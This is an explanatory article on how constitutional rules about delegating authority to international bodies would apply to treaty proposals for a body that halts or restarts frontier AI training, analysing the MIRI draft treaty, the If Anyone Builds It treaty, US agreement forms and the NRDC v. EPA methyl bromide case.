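# Domestic constitutional limits on giving international bodies binding authority, and what they mean for a body that could halt or restart frontier AI training

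## How an international decision comes to bind a state and the companies inside it

Many constitutions limit how far a state may let an international body make decisions that bind it or the people inside it. Such bodies are common. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, the World Trade Organization can adopt binding interpretations of trade agreements, and the institutions of the European Union make law that national courts apply. A constitution may permit this but require, for example, a statute, a special majority in parliament or a referendum. Some constitutional courts hold that the state cannot transfer certain powers at all. Anyone who designs a new international body, or advises a government on whether it may join one, has to work within these rules.

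The rules matter for proposals to stop the training of the most capable AI systems by treaty. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations performed. A small number of private companies do most frontier training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out a full example treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a research organisation that wants frontier training halted until it is safe. The treaty, referred to here as the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above a set size and let a treaty organisation change the limit later. A halt body is an international body, like this one, that decides whether large training runs stay stopped or may restart.

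### Bound abroad, applied at home

A binding decision is one that international law obliges a state to follow, whether or not the state voted for it. The state owes this duty to other states. A decision's domestic effect is the force it has inside the state, including whether the state's own courts and agencies must apply it to people and companies. Arguments about treaties often confuse the two.

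An international decision binds a state because the state consented earlier, usually when it joined the treaty. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", so a country with no seat on the Council in a given year must carry out resolutions it had no vote on. According to the textbook chapter *Reception of International Law in Domestic Law*, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties means that domestic legal obstacles do not justify failing to perform a treaty obligation.

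An international decision can bind a state without being enforceable in that state's courts. The International Court of Justice issues judgments that bind the states in the case, but national courts do not usually treat them as directly enforceable (Bradley and Kelley, 2008, *The Concept of International Delegation*). Conversely, a body's standards can become compulsory even if no treaty empowers it to bind states. The International Accounting Standards Board is privately funded and has no such treaty power, but an EU regulation makes its standards compulsory inside the European Union.

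Because of this distinction, a halt body could issue an order that binds the United States even though no American statute forbids the training run. The company could lawfully continue the run, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

### How states receive international law

States close that gap in one of two ways. *International Law in National Legal Systems* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2015) clearly defines the usual labels, although it avoids using them where possible. In a monist state, a ratified treaty has direct effect without further action by the legislature, although parliament may well have to approve the treaty before ratification. In a dualist state, the legislature must act to bring a ratified treaty into domestic law.

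The Netherlands is a clear case of direct reception. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012) reproduces the relevant articles of the Dutch constitution. Under Article 93, treaty provisions and resolutions of international institutions bind everyone after publication, if their content is of a kind that can bind everyone. Under Article 94, a Dutch statute that conflicts with them does not apply. The mention of resolutions is unusual and important because it covers an international body's later decisions as well as the treaty that set the body up.

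In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a treaty is "not part of English law unless and until it has been ..." by legislation, as Lord Oliver put it in a sentence quoted by The 36 Group (2023), a set of barristers. The UK Supreme Court explained the reason in its 2017 *Miller* judgment on leaving the European Union. Ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, which consists of the monarch's remaining historical powers, but only Parliament can change domestic law or authorise someone else to change it. If treaties became law automatically, ministers could change the law by signing a treaty.

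Many states don't fit entirely into either category. US courts, for example, apply some treaty provisions, called self-executing provisions, directly, but apply others only after a statute implements them.

Using data on 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, Verdier and Versteeg found that legal systems have become more likely to give treaties direct effect and to rank them above domestic law, but have also steadily widened the classes of treaty that need the legislature's approval before ratification. Legislatures seem to have shifted their control from the point when a treaty enters domestic law to the earlier point when the state joins it. Requiring prior approval is almost uncorrelated with democracy (0.06).

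Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, extended the data to 108 countries and found that legal origin and colonial history explain most of the variation between these systems. States rarely leave the model they inherited, and usually only after a major political shift. A treaty on AI is unlikely to change how Britain or the Netherlands receives international law, so its text has to work under both systems.

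### A text approved once, and decisions made later

Both systems were built around a treaty whose text is known in advance. The legislature reads the text and votes on it, either before or after ratification. When it votes, it cannot review a decision that an international body will make six years later.

International delegation occurs when a state grants an international body the power to make decisions that bind the state or have domestic effect. A promise not to train above 10^24 FLOP is a commitment, because its content is fixed at ratification, whereas giving an international body the power to change that number the following year is a delegation.

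Scholars define international delegation differently. Bradley and Kelley include any case in which two or more states empower an international body to decide or do something, even if it may only advise. They note that the legal scholar Edward Swaine reserves the term for authority to develop binding rules. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses "delegation" mainly for powers to create obligations with the force of US domestic law. The broad definition suits political scientists, who study why states cooperate at all. The narrower ones are more useful for constitutional review, because a body that can only advise doesn't displace anyone's legal authority.

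States delegate decisions because they cannot settle everything at the start. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, phases out a list of chemicals that includes methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. The parties could not agree beforehand on how to end its use, so they gave themselves the power to decide on exemptions together later. The *Harvard Law Review* note argues that without that delegation they would not have agreed on phasing it out.

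Filling in a treaty's details is hard to separate from making new law. Bradley and Kelley ask when regulation becomes so extensive, or so remote from the original treaty, that it amounts to legislation, but they do not offer a test. The distinction matters because a new treaty commitment may require a domestic procedure that a technical adjustment does not.

Britain's membership of the European Union shows that one approval can give effect to many later decisions. According to Fairclough (2017), in *New Judgment*, the *Miller* ruling held that the European Communities Act 1972 authorised a "dynamic process" by which EU law became a source of UK law and overrode even statutes. Tax Journal's *Parliament required to trigger article 50* reports that some of that law took effect without any domestic legislation. A dualist state can therefore come close to direct reception if its parliament passes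 a statute that provides for it.

Parliament later limited this arrangement through an Act of 2011, which required ministers to get approval by statute, and generally by referendum too, before ratifying a treaty that increased the EU's powers. Ministers also needed both before voting for certain decisions that would dilute the influence of individual member states. Parliament's control over a minister's vote works only if that vote can stop the decision, and it secures very little where other states can outvote the minister.

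### Four grades of power

How much a state gives away depends heavily on the body's decision rule and on where its decisions take effect. Four grades cover most of the range:

1. Advice: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and reports on policy options, which governments are free to ignore.
2. A binding decision that the state can veto: the United States, as a permanent member of the Security Council, can block a resolution that would impose sanctions.
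3. A binding decision on which the state can be outvoted: some amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund take effect over a member's objection, once 85 percent of the voting power favours them.
4. A decision that applies directly to companies: national courts in the European Union must apply the European Court of Justice's rulings on EU law in the cases before them.

The grade depends on the state as well as the body. For example, France can veto a Security Council resolution, but Germany cannot.

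Non-binding advice can still put pressure on a state. In 2006 the committee that monitors the Convention Against Torture called on the United States to close the detention facility at Guantanamo Bay, and its comment drew a great deal of attention even though it had no binding force. But constitutional courts rarely object to pressure of this kind.

A veto protects a state less than it appears to. Bradley and Kelley observe that even the permanent members of the Security Council have delegated some authority. The Charter forbids most uses of force unless the Council authorises them, and no member can grant that authorisation alone. A halt body could easily have the same structure. If the treaty itself bans large training runs and a restart needs the body's approval, a state with a veto can block a restart or any new restrictions, but it needs the other members' agreement to lift the original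 ban.

The scale also simplifies, because voting rules and domestic effect can vary separately. States could design a body that acts only by unanimity but whose decisions apply directly to companies. Political scientists make a related distinction between pooling, where states decide jointly, and delegation in a strict sense, which Hooghe and Marks (2014) define as a conditional grant of authority to an independent body. An executive council of governments is an example of pooling, and a director-general with power to act alone is an example of delegation. How precise the mandate is and how easily a state can leave also matter a good deal. The Security Council's power is so broad partly because the Council can act on a "threat to the peace", which is a very loose standard. A body told to lift a ban on training when training is "safe" would have similar latitude.

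### Why constitutions restrict delegation

Constitutions assign the power to make law, normally to an elected legislature. The most basic concern is that a binding decision by an outside body can interfere with that assignment. Several European countries had to amend their constitutions as European integration advanced.

International bodies are also less accountable to voters, who can remove a government whose rules they dislike. Voters have little control over an international council in which their government casts one vote among many, and almost none over its technical staff. Critics in the United States say that delegation lets barely accountable bodies restrict citizens' freedom. The *Harvard Law Review* note summarises their case but disputes what follows from it.

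Domestic law also protects individual rights. In Britain, ministers cannot use a treaty to take away rights without Parliament. Courts can protect rights by reviewing a domestic regulator's order, but they may have no power over an international body. This concern grows when a decision applies to private persons, which is why Bradley and Kelley hold that a tribunal's ability to hear cases against individuals adds to the drawbacks of delegation.

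A state that delegates authority is using its sovereignty as well as limiting it, because the capacity to make binding agreements is itself an attribute of sovereignty. Delegation also makes promises believable, since a body that can monitor and enforce them gives each party less reason to cheat. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found some form of delegation in almost half of all international agreements. That figure offers little reassurance to the designer of a body that could halt AI training, because states most often delegate dispute settlement, and Bradley and Kelley judge that delegation of power to make new binding rules is relatively rare.

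### Private companies and a moving limit

A halt on AI training raises these concerns sharply, partly because the duty would fall on governments while companies do the training. Under the MIRI draft, each state promises to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limits. Even where treaties apply directly in domestic law, a court may find little in this clause to apply to a developer, since it tells the state what to do, not the company. In practice, the state has to enact a ban. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 to make US firms comply with that convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

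A compute limit written into a statute would go out of date quickly. Better algorithms and data make models trained with the same number of FLOP more capable, so a limit that was cautious when parliament voted may be too loose two years later. Much of the constitutional difficulty comes from choosing whether to put a number in the statute or refer to whatever limit the halt body has set. If the number is in the statute, the legislature has to amend it every time the treaty limit changes. Referring to the halt body's limit avoids this, but it lets an outside body write part of the criminal or regulatory law.

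The limit would also have to rise, or the halt would never end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a cap on computation that rises in steps as conditions are met, and considers a council of experts whose approval would trigger each step. Finke expects governments' views of AI risk to change faster than their views in most other fields. A government that had come to think training was safe might have to wait for a council that disagreed, or that weighed mass unemployment differently against the risk of losing control of AI systems. Finke thinks states would see this as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join.

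## The powers a halt body would hold

The MIRI draft sets up an Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks AI chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the technical rules. The Technical Body works under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and other states can join the agreement without getting a seat. The Council might grow, but MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two founders.

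The Council acts only when all its members agree, and any one member can veto a decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues kept the number of deciding states small so that the agreement could change quickly. They leave any additional seats to be negotiated, and they expect powerful states to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be reported in advance and approved, while smaller runs need neither step. A separate ban on post-training, which is further training of an existing model, starts at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The upper limit was deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about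 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 keeps the 10^22 and 10^24 limits.

### The clauses by grade

The ban delegates authority only through the clauses that let someone change its numerical limit, apply that limit to a particular training run or make exceptions. The limit itself delegates nothing, because it is fixed at ratification. The table grades each delegation 2 if the state can veto the decision, 3 if the state cannot stop it or has no vote, and 4 if the decision applies directly to companies.

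| Power | Who decides | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10^24 FLOP | The treaty text | No delegation | No delegation |
| Lasting change to a threshold | Technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
| Emergency change, for 30 days | Director-General | Grade 2 or 3, depending on how one reads the veto | Grade 3 |
| Approval of a run above 10^22 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site | Grade 3, close to 4 | Grade 3, close to 4 |
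| Order to pause a run | Technical body, subject to veto | Grade 2 | Grade 3, close to 4 |
| Restart of an unlawful run | Technical body, subject to veto | Grade 3 | Grade 3 |
| Amendment of the treaty | Council, by consensus | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |

No power in the table fully fits grade 4, because Article IV places its duties on governments. But inspections and pause orders come close, because they apply to one identifiable run at one company's facility.

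The emergency power is the hardest to classify. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Article III also gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body, but it is unclear whether a member could use it on the first day or would have to wait until the 30 days were over. Article III also has no rule on whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31. The US and Chinese governments would both want these points settled before signing, because on the least favourable reading one official could bind them more or less indefinitely.

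The rule for lasting changes is similarly loose. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, but in Article XIV it "may change" them, subject to the veto. If Article III's wording governs, the Council has to approve each change, whereas under Article XIV's a new threshold takes effect unless a member objects. The United States can block a change either way, but under Article XIV's wording its obligations can change if its representative stays silent.

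The power to approve mid-sized runs works differently from the body's other powers. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site and approve in writing before training starts. Either may refuse or demand modifications. A veto can only block action, so a government could not use one to get a run approved. An American company planning a run of 10^23 FLOP in Texas would need the consent of a Chinese official, whatever the US government thought of the run. This raises a separate constitutional problem about who may exercise public power. A French company would need the consent of both inspectors, neither of whom would represent France.

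Each of the two founders would have more power to block a pause than to secure a restart. The technical body can pause "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until the body deems the run safe. The clause sets no time limit, and an order against a whole class of runs looks much more like regulation than like a decision in a single case. The United States could veto a pause on an American run, but it could not use its veto to restart a run that broke the limits. A party that discovers such a run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval, which China could veto.

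The amendment clause is the most important one for every other party. The Council sends a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. Japan's parliament, for example, would approve a treaty whose main text two foreign governments could later rewrite. Japan's remaining protection would be to withdraw on twelve months' notice.

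The founders also have an advantage in disputes. If the Council finds a violation, it can require a party to give up AI hardware, among other measures. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against themselves.

### The version published with the book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, has its own treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *A Draft of a Treaty* has the same thresholds but different voting rules. It provides for a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected to two-year terms. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto.

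The Director-General has the same 30-day emergency power. After 30 days, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes. A quorum is ten members and a majority of those voting decides, so six votes can be enough. The United States and China could both vote against a lower training limit and still be bound by it.

Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty requires a two-thirds council vote to exempt a particular activity, such as medical technology or safety evaluations. If that means two thirds of all fifteen members, ten must agree and six can block an exemption. Changing the general threshold takes only a simple majority, so raising it for everyone could be easier than exempting one medical project, unless the increase were so large that it counted as a change to the treaty's purpose.

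Mid-sized runs are easier to get approved than under the MIRI draft. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

Amendments are much harder to pass because any party, however small, can block one. Under *Article XIV* from If Anyone Builds It, every party has to accept an amendment. If the council recommends it, the amendment passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

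Different states can be overruled under the two texts. In the MIRI draft, the United States can block any lasting change to the training limit, while Japan has no vote on the limit or on the treaty text. In the book version, Japan can block any amendment and may win a council seat, but the United States can lose a vote on the training limit, the number that matters most to it. A US administration would probably find the MIRI draft easier to defend at home. Most other governments would find the book version easier to defend to their parliaments, though they too could be outvoted on the limit.

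### Continuing, tightening and lifting

A halt can involve three decisions, which raise different constitutional problems. Continuing a halt keeps an existing limit in force. Tightening it lowers the limit or stops runs that the limit allows. Lifting it raises or removes the limit. Which of these decisions a state has delegated depends on the treaty's default, meaning what happens if the body does nothing.

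The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, so the ban stays in place if the body does nothing. Continuing the ban delegates no power, because the legislature agreed to an indefinite ban when it approved the treaty. Letting the body tighten the ban is a delegation, because the body would be creating duties that no legislature has seen.

The power to lift a halt is also delegated, but it is milder because a decision to lift puts no new duty on anyone. Article IV does not oblige a state to let its companies train, so a government that thought the restart premature could keep its own ban without changing its law. It would lose the other states' promise to hold back, which may well be what it cared about most.

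The hard case for the power to lift a halt is a refusal to lift it, which keeps a state bound after it has become convinced that training is safe. The state loses some freedom, but states accept a similar loss in most treaties. Finke quotes Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty ends, or a party leaves it, either as the treaty provides or with the consent of all parties. A court could reasonably find that the ban continues because of the state's original promise, and that the refusal adds nothing to that promise.

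A treaty that expires reverses the default, because the halt lifts by itself and continuing it takes a new decision. Finke recommends that an agreement on frontier AI end after five years. Before then, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The organisation would only advise, which is grade 1. If the treaty instead let a council that could outvote its members decide whether to extend, the parties would be delegating the power to continue the halt. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for extending a fixed-term treaty. It had an initial term of 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

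Finke leaves the decision with the parties because some will be more worried about AI than others, and an organisation acting alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict. But one reluctant government could apparently end the halt by refusing to extend it. Finke mentions a variation in which only some of the parties need to agree to move to the next phase. That would solve the holdout problem by putting the remaining parties in grade 3.

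A third default is that training may go ahead until the body stops it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty of this type, with strict oversight of development above a compute threshold and a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under such a treaty the decision to halt is delegated, because a legislature that ratified it would approve a procedure for halting without knowing whether a halt would ever come.

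None of these designs clearly separates adjusting a limit from ending the halt. As Finke points out, raising a compute limit far enough amounts to terminating the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, threshold changes go through the technical body and "fundamental revisions" go through the amendment clause, but the draft does not define when a threshold change becomes a fundamental revision. This matters little to the United States and China, which control both routes, but it would matter a great deal in the book version, where a majority of the council can change a threshold and a single party can block an amendment.

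The treaty text also gives very little guidance on when to lift a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their discussion, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But the articles that govern changes to the thresholds contain none of these. A court asking what standard the body must apply would find only the treaty's general purpose of preventing superintelligence.

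### Other proposals

No treaty in force gives an international body anything close to the power to halt or restart frontier AI training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention puts no specific duty on states concerning general-purpose models. Official contacts between the United States and China, the two states that matter most, are also far more modest. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports plans for warnings about serious incidents and for exchanges on how to test advanced models, neither of which would take a decision away from either government.

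Support for something stronger grew during 2026, though mostly in outline. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a rough framework shared by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They favoured bodies that would set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems that are too dangerous. The United States would set the terms for a body with international reach. Two weeks later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to throttle development. The campaign group PauseAI goes further and wants all UN members to sign a treaty creating an agency that could grant approvals.

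Other proposals would enforce the limits in hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one, a "Global Compute Pause Button", that combines FLOP caps with chip registries and offline licensing. The paper describes the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation, and as dependent on mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that are not yet good enough for the purpose. Scher and colleagues mention a related option that they left out of their draft, in which chips would need continuing approval from several states to run. This option matters constitutionally because, if a foreign government can disable a chip by withholding a licence, its decision takes effect inside the country without any domestic court or agency applying it.

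The MIRI draft remains the most useful test case because its clauses are specific enough to analyse, and other researchers have begun to build on it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses the draft's regime as its model of what restraint would require.

A purely national ban avoids the problem of delegation. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Congress could repeal such a law at any time, but the law would not stop training in China.

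### One training run under each decision

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as was used for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly in 2025. That much compute is five times the MIRI draft's upper limit. At the same efficiency, the run would take ten years on sixteen H100 chips or about six days on 10,000.

If the halt continues, the run is unlawful from the day the treaty and its implementing statute take effect, without any decision by an international official. The company could ask for an exception, which the technical body could grant but either the United States or China could veto. In the book version, an exception would need a two-thirds vote of the council.

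Lowering the limit makes no difference to a run that is already unlawful, so suppose the limit has risen to 10^25 FLOP and the run is under way with the necessary approvals. On the second day the Director-General, alarmed by test results, lowers the limit to 10^24. The United States then has to stop a run that was lawful the day before because of one official's decision, unless its general veto applies at once. Under the MIRI draft, it can refuse to approve the change after 30 days, and the limit returns to 10^25. In the book version, six other governments could keep the lower limit in place. Even under the MIRI draft, the company might not be able to resume straight away. A run that a state has halted for exceeding the limit needs the technical body's approval to restart, and it is unclear whether this requirement still applies once the lower limit has lapsed. If it does, China could keep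 the run stopped.

Suppose the limit is still 10^24 FLOP and the technical body proposes raising it to 10^25. If China objects, the ban stays, and the United States has no way under the treaty to lift it. If both governments agree, the run is no longer prohibited, but it still needs written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors at the site because it is far above 10^22 FLOP. China could therefore still block this particular run. If Congress had written 10^24 into the implementing statute, the run would also remain illegal in the United States until Congress changed the number.

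## United States: the form of the agreement and the legal force of later decisions

A US president can bring the country into a halt agreement in three ways. Each would bind the United States under international law, but they differ in who has to approve the agreement and in whether it could stop a company from training a model.

The first is a treaty in the American sense, which needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, a legal briefing for Congress. The second is a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve by ordinary statute. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the World Trade Organization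 this way. The third is a sole executive agreement, which rests on the president's own constitutional powers and does not need approval from Congress.

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) explains how each form of agreement ranks against federal statutes. The last column of the table applies that ranking to a ban on training.

| Form | Who approves it | If it conflicts with an earlier federal statute | Could it ban a private training run? |
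|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators present, then the president | The treaty prevails if it is self-executing | Perhaps, but criminal penalties probably need a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses and the president | The agreement prevails if it is self-executing | Yes, if the approving statute contains the ban |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The statute usually prevails | Almost certainly not |

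A sole executive agreement is the weakest basis for a ban because it cannot give the president any new power over companies. The agreements of this kind that the Supreme Court has upheld mainly settled claims between Americans and foreign governments, which presidents have done for more than 200 years. Regulating what a company may compute falls within Congress's power over commerce, and courts have ranked sole executive agreements below federal statutes on such subjects.

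A president might argue that existing statutes provide enough authority to make the agreement. The Obama administration defended its power to join an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly on the ground that it already had statutory authority to carry the agreement out, although no statute expressly authorised it to make one. Critics reply that the power to make an agreement must itself come from the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department relies on statutes more than on any other source of authority for its executive agreements, and some of those statutes contain no explicit power to make one. The argument would support a halt only if a statute already lets an agency stop a training run, because the agreement cannot supply that power itself.

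Courts have not settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been submitted as a treaty, a federal appeals court held that the question was political and not one for judges to decide. In practice, presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements as treaties, and the Senate has declared several times that it will consider militarily significant limits on US armaments only in that form. A 1961 statute is less strict and allows either a treaty or further legislation. Both houses of Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, which was a five-year stopgap. A compute limit may not count as a limit on armaments, but the Senate would have a stronger case for insisting on a treaty if the limit also covered the Defense Department's own models.

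Whichever form the president chose, both houses of Congress would probably have to act. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot by itself authorize spending public money, and have suggested that it cannot create criminal liability either, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. A halt needs money for inspectors and, realistically, penalties for developers. A treaty would therefore need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then a statute, while Congress could approve a congressional-executive agreement and enact the ban in one bill.

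A president can also make executive agreements under the authority of an existing treaty, which could be useful for a limit that changes. The Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over American troops because the security treaty between the two countries provided for such an agreement and the Senate knew it was planned when it approved the treaty. Similarly, a US-Mexican commission on boundaries and water makes decisions, called minutes, that the United States can approve one at a time. A halt treaty could authorise the president to accept each new threshold in the same way. An American official would then agree to every change, but a developer would have to obey the new threshold only if the treaty or a statute gave it domestic effect.

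### Limits on every agreement

No agreement can authorise what the Constitution forbids. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), military courts overseas had tried civilian wives of American servicemen for murder without a jury. A plurality of the justices wrote that an agreement with a foreign nation cannot free Congress, or any other branch, from the Constitution's restraints. In 1988 the Court repeated this principle and called it well established. A treaty on halting frontier AI training could not, for example, authorise searches of American data centres that the Fourth Amendment prohibits.

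Federalism is a smaller obstacle. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Court considered a statute that protected migratory birds under a treaty covering the United States and Canada. Two lower courts had struck down similar statutes from before the treaty, holding that they invaded powers reserved to the states. The Supreme Court held that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass a law to carry it out, even on a subject that the states would otherwise control. Congress probably does not need a treaty to regulate large training runs, because they are commercial activity on a national scale.

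*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows why the drafting of an implementing statute matters. Federal prosecutors charged a woman under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, one of the two American precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for a statute to carry out a halt. She had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on the thumb. The Court left *Holland* in place, over the objections of two justices, but presumed that Congress had not meant to take over the policing of ordinary local crime and read the Act as not covering her. A defendant who had trained a small model on sixteen chips in a university basement might likewise argue that Congress had not meant to cover such local conduct. Congress could largely defeat that argument by stating the lower threshold plainly in the statute.

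### The methyl bromide case

The other precedent, the Clean Air Act's treatment of the Montreal Protocol, led to the most important American case on an international body's later decisions. The Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for amounts that the parties permitted for critical uses. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

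The exemption for 2005 took nearly two years to agree. The EPA invited applications from users in May 2002 and then requested about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and called a special meeting for March 2004, where they accepted American critical uses of 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties also attached the conditions that a country should allow new production only where stocks were insufficient and only after taking all feasible steps to reduce use.

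The EPA's rule allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It argued that the agency should have subtracted existing stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the American allocation, and reserved those stocks for critical users. It also wanted the agency to reconsider whether 8,942 tonnes was the smallest feasible amount. The EPA answered that it had kept to the agreed totals and that the rest of the parties' decisions urged action but did not require it.

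All of these complaints were based on the assumption that the parties' decisions bound the agency as law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that assumption in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the decisions are not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts cannot enforce them.

Judge Randolph, who wrote the opinion, was plainly worried about giving the decisions the force of a statute. That could mean Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body, which raised doubts under the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its power to make law. Otherwise, it would mean Congress had let that body amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent, which raised doubts under Article II, the part of the Constitution that governs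 treaty-making. The court avoided having to resolve these doubts by reading the Act and the Protocol as creating a continuing political commitment, which it found "far more plausible."

The court also relied on the Protocol's text, which contained no conditions on the exemption, only a promise to decide on it later. The judges called this an "agreement to agree". A later decision can help a court interpret an ambiguous term, but here there was no term to interpret. The other parties' behaviour seemed to confirm this reading, since they met again after the EPA's rule took effect and did not use the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

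Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to conserve fossil fuel but do not specify how. Their representatives later reach a consensus to lower the speed limit on major highways to 45 miles per hour. Randolph wrote that no one would think this had changed American law.

Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its reach. Edwards thought the case was decided by two points, that nothing in the Protocol indicated such decisions would bind domestic courts and that the decisions did not interpret any of the Protocol's terms. Randolph had drawn an analogy with an earlier ruling that judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) do not set standards for reviewing federal agencies, but Edwards thought that ruling irrelevant. Edwards considered it an open question whether a tribunal's judgment binds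 American courts when the United States has promised in advance to accept the outcome.

### Did the court ignore Congress?

The most serious criticism is that Congress had already told the EPA and the courts what to do. As Cotter (2008) points out in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, the Clean Air Act forbids any reading of it that would abrogate the country's duty to implement the Protocol fully. Under the Protocol, the exemption depends on what the parties agree. On this view, the court set aside a clear instruction because of a constitutional concern that it never tested.

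Cotter also thinks the speed-limit example is unfair. The imaginary fuel treaty gave nobody the power to set speed limits, whereas the Protocol banned a named chemical and left the parties to decide the exceptions. This objection is sound, and the MIRI draft is much more like the Protocol than the fuel treaty, because it names the quantity that its technical body may change and the procedure for changing it.

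The court's defenders can fairly point to the statute, however. Congress defined the Montreal Protocol, for the purposes of the Act, to include later "adjustments" and amendments that have entered into force. Because it listed these two kinds of later change and did not mention decisions, it presumably left decisions out on purpose. Both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. The record also does not support Cotter's claim that the EPA permitted more than the parties had agreed, because the EPA's rule matched their totals. The dispute was about the conditions, and a case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007), observes that the court never decided whether the parties could attach conditions at all or could only permit or refuse production.

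This reply works less well for the totals. The Protocol itself contained the ban and excepted only what the parties permitted, so production above 7,659 tonnes would arguably have broken the treaty text that Congress did incorporate. But the court treated the amounts, like the conditions, as the product of an agreement to agree. Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, warned in *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris) that the ruling seemed to let the EPA ignore the limits entirely.

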